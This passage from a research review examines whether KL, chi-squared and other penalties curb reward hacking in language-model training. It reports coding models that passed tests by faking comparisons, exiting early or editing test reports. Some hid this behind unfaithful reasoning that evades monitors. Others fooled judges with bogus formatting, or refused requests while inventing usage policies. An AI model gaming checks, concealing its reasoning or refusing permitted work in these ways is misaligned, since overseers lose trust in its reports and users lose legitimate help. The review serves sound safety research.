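| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below its base policy, and every penalty prevented that. For the language model, though, most of the benefit was in avoiding this loss, which leaving the model untrained would also have done. Training with the KL penalty gained only 0.44 points over the base policy, while unpenalised training lost 7.2. The chi-squared penalty beat KL by 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07). These figures use the best coefficient for each penalty, which developers couldn't identify without access to the true reward.

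In the simulators, the choice of what to penalise made a bigger difference. A penalty on actions compares what two policies do in the same situation. An insulin policy that gives slightly less than the base policy at each step is close to it by this measure, yet its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The penalty in the last column also covers divergence in the situations the policy reaches. It depends on a density ratio that can't be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

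### Language models trained with and without a KL penalty

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with no penalty, a KL penalty, or gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward regions where small changes to the model barely change its reward. The idea is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the proxy reward. This method does not keep the model near the reference policy.

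The chat rows show win rates against reference responses. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with either another language model or a fixed rule as the judge.

| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
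| Maths, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, rule as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, rule as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The fourth row gives the strongest support for the KL penalty. The unpenalised 1.5B model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, while the penalised one improved by 18 points. In such runs, models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5B mathematics results come from single runs, but a 54-point difference is hard to attribute to chance. With a rule-based judge, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's.

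Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every row, so a model doesn't have to stay close to the base model to avoid these exploits. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong answer if the proxy reward had a broad, flat error around that answer.

They also tried replacing the reference policy with the current model at regular intervals. In theory, i rounds at a given β have the same optimum as one round at β/i, as in the earlier example of repeated tuning. In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia summariser's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no single value of β matched that. A measure of distance from the base model can't explain this difference in quality between procedures with the same theoretical optimum. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't benefit from resets, scoring 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

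Other experiments found little benefit from a KL penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against a judge that gives a score without reasoning first. As training continued, the models' scores rose with that judge but fell with a stronger "gold" judge. They left out the KL penalty by default because adding one had not improved performance. In the gold-model experiments of Gao and co-authors, a penalty acted much like early stopping. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for confidence in their own answers, a proxy that a model can satisfy by becoming certain of any answer. A KL penalty slowed the resulting collapse but didn't prevent it.

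Software errors may explain part of the disagreement. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), widely used training libraries compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly, so a run "with KL" may not optimise the intended objective. If the penalty failed to reduce reward hacking in one of these experiments, the cause could be the implementation or the penalty itself.

### Coding models that hack despite the penalty

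Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) varied the KL penalty in an environment built to be hackable (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, March 2026). They trained open models on programming problems that the models could almost never solve. Three tricks would pass the tests anyway: making every comparison return "true", exiting before the tests ran, and altering the test report. The researchers described these tricks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them.

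Four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters all learned to hack their reward under most of the penalty strengths tried (β of 0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a wider sweep up to β = 0.1 with one of the models, a smaller β made hacking appear sooner.

This is unsurprising under the reweighting view. Suppose the untuned model would hack once in 1,000 attempts. A tuned model that always hacks would then have a KL divergence from it of at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty for that divergence is 0.14 points, while the reward for passing the tests was 4 points. With these numbers, β would have to exceed about 0.58 to keep hacking below half of all attempts. The real threshold would differ, because this type of training rescales rewards and averages the penalty over tokens, but the penalties in the experiment were small compared with the reward for hacking.

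The penalty changed what the models wrote before hacking. Without it, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model reasoned openly about the trick it was going to use. With β at 0.02, the model hacked about as often, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, UK AISI found the same difference in three pairs of Olmo runs. For a Qwen model of similar size, the share of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

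A KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. The code must contain the trick to get the reward, so training keeps the trick despite the penalty. But if the model can produce the trick without first describing it, describing it increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so training removes the description. In support of this explanation, UK AISI found that applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Adding a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning, as judged by another model, almost eliminated it, though training against such a judge may teach a model to fool the judge.

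If the reference policy rarely writes about cheating, the penalty for moving away from it penalizes the tuned model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. This matters for safety because developers often monitor that reasoning to catch hacking.

One possible benefit of the penalty is less misbehaviour of other kinds. In separate tests, such as whether a model would frame a colleague or disable a monitor, models that hacked openly misbehaved about three times as often as those that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. UK AISI suggests that reasoning about a hack might make a model generalise more from it. But the difference isn't consistent across models. In the March experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged a misalignment score of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with β at 0.02. Golechha and colleagues also caution that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model whose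 reasoning is unfaithful.

### Why some developers drop the penalty

Many recipes for training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty because it slows learning. Lambert reports that the developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that use a command line, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Lambert says the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 also have no reference policy, but UK AISI lists Kimi among the developers that use a KL penalty or an equivalent. The recipe may have changed, since Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty. UK AISI says it is unclear what companies with closed models do.

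Lambert justifies dropping the penalty by arguing that rewards a program can check are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models. Ackermann's results with a rule as judge fit this. But UK AISI's rewards also came from a program, and the models learned to attack it. The case for dropping the penalty is therefore strongest when the checker is hard to exploit.

### Keeping a pretraining or likelihood term

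OpenAI's InstructGPT mixed ordinary text into reinforcement learning. Its objective added

γ × (average log probability of pretraining text under the tuned model),

where γ sets the strength of the term. Lambert quotes the reason, which was to repair "performance regressions on public NLP datasets". The term was a remedy for lost abilities, and its developers didn't add it to prevent reward hacking.

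There is also no strong reason to expect the pretraining term to reduce reward hacking. The term constrains the model's predictions on web pages and books, which affects its responses to users' prompts only through shared parameters. A model can learn to flatter users and still predict the next word of an encyclopedia article as well as before. A direct test would vary the term's weight, γ, while holding the KL penalty fixed, and measure an exploit such as flattery. Lambert's account of the method includes no such test.

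In 2024, Zhihan Liu and co-authors proposed a method closer to the KL penalty. They add a supervised loss to DPO that raises the tuned model's probability of responses from the reference policy. Averaged over those responses, log π equals a constant minus the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), so this loss also penalises distance from the reference policy. But the forward KL matters less for rare exploits than the reverse KL, which ordinary penalised training uses. Suppose tuning raises the probability of D from 0.1% to 50% and halves the probability of everything else. The forward KL is 0.69, and it would still be 0.69 if D had started at one in a billion. The reverse KL is 2.8 in the first case and 9.7 in the second.

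The method nevertheless has a guarantee against overoptimisation. The proof assumes that the set of models the network can represent is convex, which roughly means that it contains every mixture of its members. Real language models don't satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it.

Their counterexample is the one with a safe response and two rare responses, one good and one bad. The network can represent only two policies, each of which favours one of the rare responses. If the comparisons include neither rare response, DPO's loss is the same for both policies. The supervised loss is also the same, because the reference policy gives the two rare responses equal probability, so training may return the policy that favours the bad response. If the set of policies were convex, the network could also represent an even mixture of the two. The supervised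 loss would be lower for the mixture, because the logarithm heavily penalises giving either rare response a very low probability.

Other versions of the method apply the likelihood term to the preferred responses instead of to reference samples. Lambert describes one from 2024 that was meant to keep preferred responses likely in absolute terms, since DPO alone only makes them likelier than the rejected ones. In later experiments by Razin and co-authors, such a term stopped DPO from undoing a model's refusals. But Rashidinejad and Tian proved that it doesn't rule out their second type of reward hacking, in which a good response loses probability because of an unlucky comparison. So there is good evidence that these terms keep preferred responses likely, but not that they reduce exploitation of a faulty reward.

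### Matching a target distribution

Reward maximisation with a KL penalty already has a target distribution, and that target includes the reward's errors, so choosing a target distribution is not necessarily safer than maximising a reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on the proxy reward. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, so does the target, and a method that matches the target more closely also reproduces the error more closely.

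The filtered target described earlier, the reference policy with all rejected answers removed, limits how much tuning can amplify an exploit. If 10% of the reference policy's answers that pass a faulty checker are hacks, 10% of the target's answers are also hacks.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares this filtered baseline with what training produces. Because a model uses the same parameters for many prompts, what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others, which can make hacks rarer or more common than in the baseline. In one setting, training made hacks rarer. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the model back to the baseline and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In the opposite case, plain gradient descent left only hacks and accuracy fell to zero, so the baseline would have been far better. Staying close to the base model helps only if its mix of accepted answers is better than the mix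 training would reach.

Kruszewski and co-authors' experiment on proofs was the clearest test of distribution matching described earlier, but it can't show whether models kept closer to the base model hack their reward less. The proof checker gave little chance of earning a reward with a wrong answer, and the experiment measured how many different problems the models could solve. A test of hacking would need to use the same losses with a checker that accepts some wrong answers.

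### Can staying close make hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a more cautious first stage of tuning leads to more reward hacking later. They tuned Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each model further by reinforcement learning. The proxy reward in this second stage was the average score of three small reward models trained on general chat data. The true reward was accuracy on GSM8K.

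Sahoo and colleagues divided each reward by its value at the start of the second stage, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy reward. They called the result the Goodhart gap. To measure hacking damage, they added up the gap over training, counting it only when it was positive.

| β in the first stage | Hacking damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
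| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rises with β across the three settings tested, and Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with a p-value below 0.05. But three damage values can fall in only six orders, so there is a one-in-six chance that they would increase with β even if β had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that three settings are too few to establish the shape of the curve they fit.

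The measure of damage has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, which means the true reward had grown more than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. The paper interprets negative values the other way round, as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance. For the smallest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, which suggests division by a number close to zero. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to each starting reward to avoid dividing by exactly zero. If the model answered no problems correctly in its first evaluation and 36% in a later one, the gap would be about −3 million. The most extreme value in the experiment may therefore record a large improvement in true accuracy, which the damage score counts as zero. Because each run has its own starting values, the three damage scores also aren't in the same units.

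The proposed explanation is that a high β makes a model's responses less varied, and so more exposed to the reward models' blind spots. But the entropies, which measure this variety, were almost identical after the first stage, at about 0.81 to 0.82. During the second stage, responses became slightly more varied in the model with the highest β and slightly less varied in the one with the lowest.

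The theory doesn't support the proposed cause either. The paper's proposition is that entropy can't increase as β rises, but the proof's conclusion is that it can't decrease. The proof also omits a term for the reference policy, and when that term is included, neither statement holds in general. In the four-response example, entropy is 0.16 at β = 0.25, rises to 1.18 at β = 1, and falls toward the reference policy's 0.90 as β grows further.

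Finally, the second-stage penalty was proportional to the β used in the first stage, and it was based on distance from each model's own first-stage checkpoint. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of staying closer to the base model in the first stage from the effect of a stronger penalty in the second. The stronger penalty could have held back gains in true accuracy and so widened the gap. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give all three models the same second-stage penalty.

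The reported numbers are very weak evidence that closeness to the base model makes hacking worse, though the claim could still be true. A model that starts close to the base model has no special protection once a new round of training begins, and the reward models in that round may be unreliable on its responses.

### Comparing models with the same real improvement

All these experiments are hard to interpret, mainly because a model closer to the base model has usually been optimised less. An untuned model has a divergence of zero and has learned neither exploits nor anything useful from the reward. If a penalty halves both the hacking and the real improvement, developers could have got the same result by stopping training sooner. To find out whether closeness itself helps, we need to compare models with the same gain in true reward.

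In the four-response example, all three policies below have an average true reward of 1.16, up from 0.50 for the reference policy.

| Penalty | Average proxy reward | KL from reference | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.79 | 1.36 | 0.61 | 5.2% |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 2.23 | 2.04 | 26.6% |
| Chi-squared and KL, β = 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.44 | 0.8% |

Here the closer policies hack less for the same real improvement, and the combined penalty does best. But the example again favours closeness, because the overrated response is the rarest one. If the reference policy often gave that response, a small divergence would be enough to make it dominate. The Mixtral experiment, in which an agent learned to keep silent, showed that a simple exploit can need very little divergence.

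Some studies compare models matched on some measure, though usually not on true reward. *iADD* (2026) compares image generators' output diversity at a fixed proxy reward, and their reward at a fixed diversity. It finds that a KL penalty reduces exploitation but also limits performance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares how likely models are to produce bad outputs when their average rewards are similar. The closest template is a study that Lambert calls "RL's razor", which compared models that performed equally well on a new task. Those trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from the original model and kept more of their older abilities. The study measured forgetting, but researchers could use the same design to measure hacking.

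A fair test would use a task that models can both improve at and cheat on, such as programming problems with some visible, exploitable tests and some hidden ones. Researchers would train the same model without a penalty, with KL and chi-squared penalties of several strengths, with a likelihood term, and toward a fixed target distribution. They would save checkpoints throughout training and pick those that solve, say, 10 percentage points more problems than the base model, as measured by the hidden tests. They would then give these checkpoints new problems and compare how often each one cheats on the problems it fails to solve. Each method would need several training runs, and methods that never reach the 10-point gain should stay in the results, since a penalty too strong to allow improvement shouldn't count as a success.

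UK AISI's environment would need changes to serve this purpose, because its researchers chose problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. That leaves almost no real improvement to match, and nearly all the reward comes from cheating. Mixing in easier problems would fix this. The test should also include exploits that the base model produces at different rates, because theory predicts that staying close to the base model protects more against rare exploits.

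The true reward has to come from something that the models can't exploit either. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models trained against judges that reason before scoring got high scores from the larger "gold" judge by refusing a request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and praising the refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model used this strategy to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark. If we matched models on that judge's scores, we would count the exploit as real improvement.
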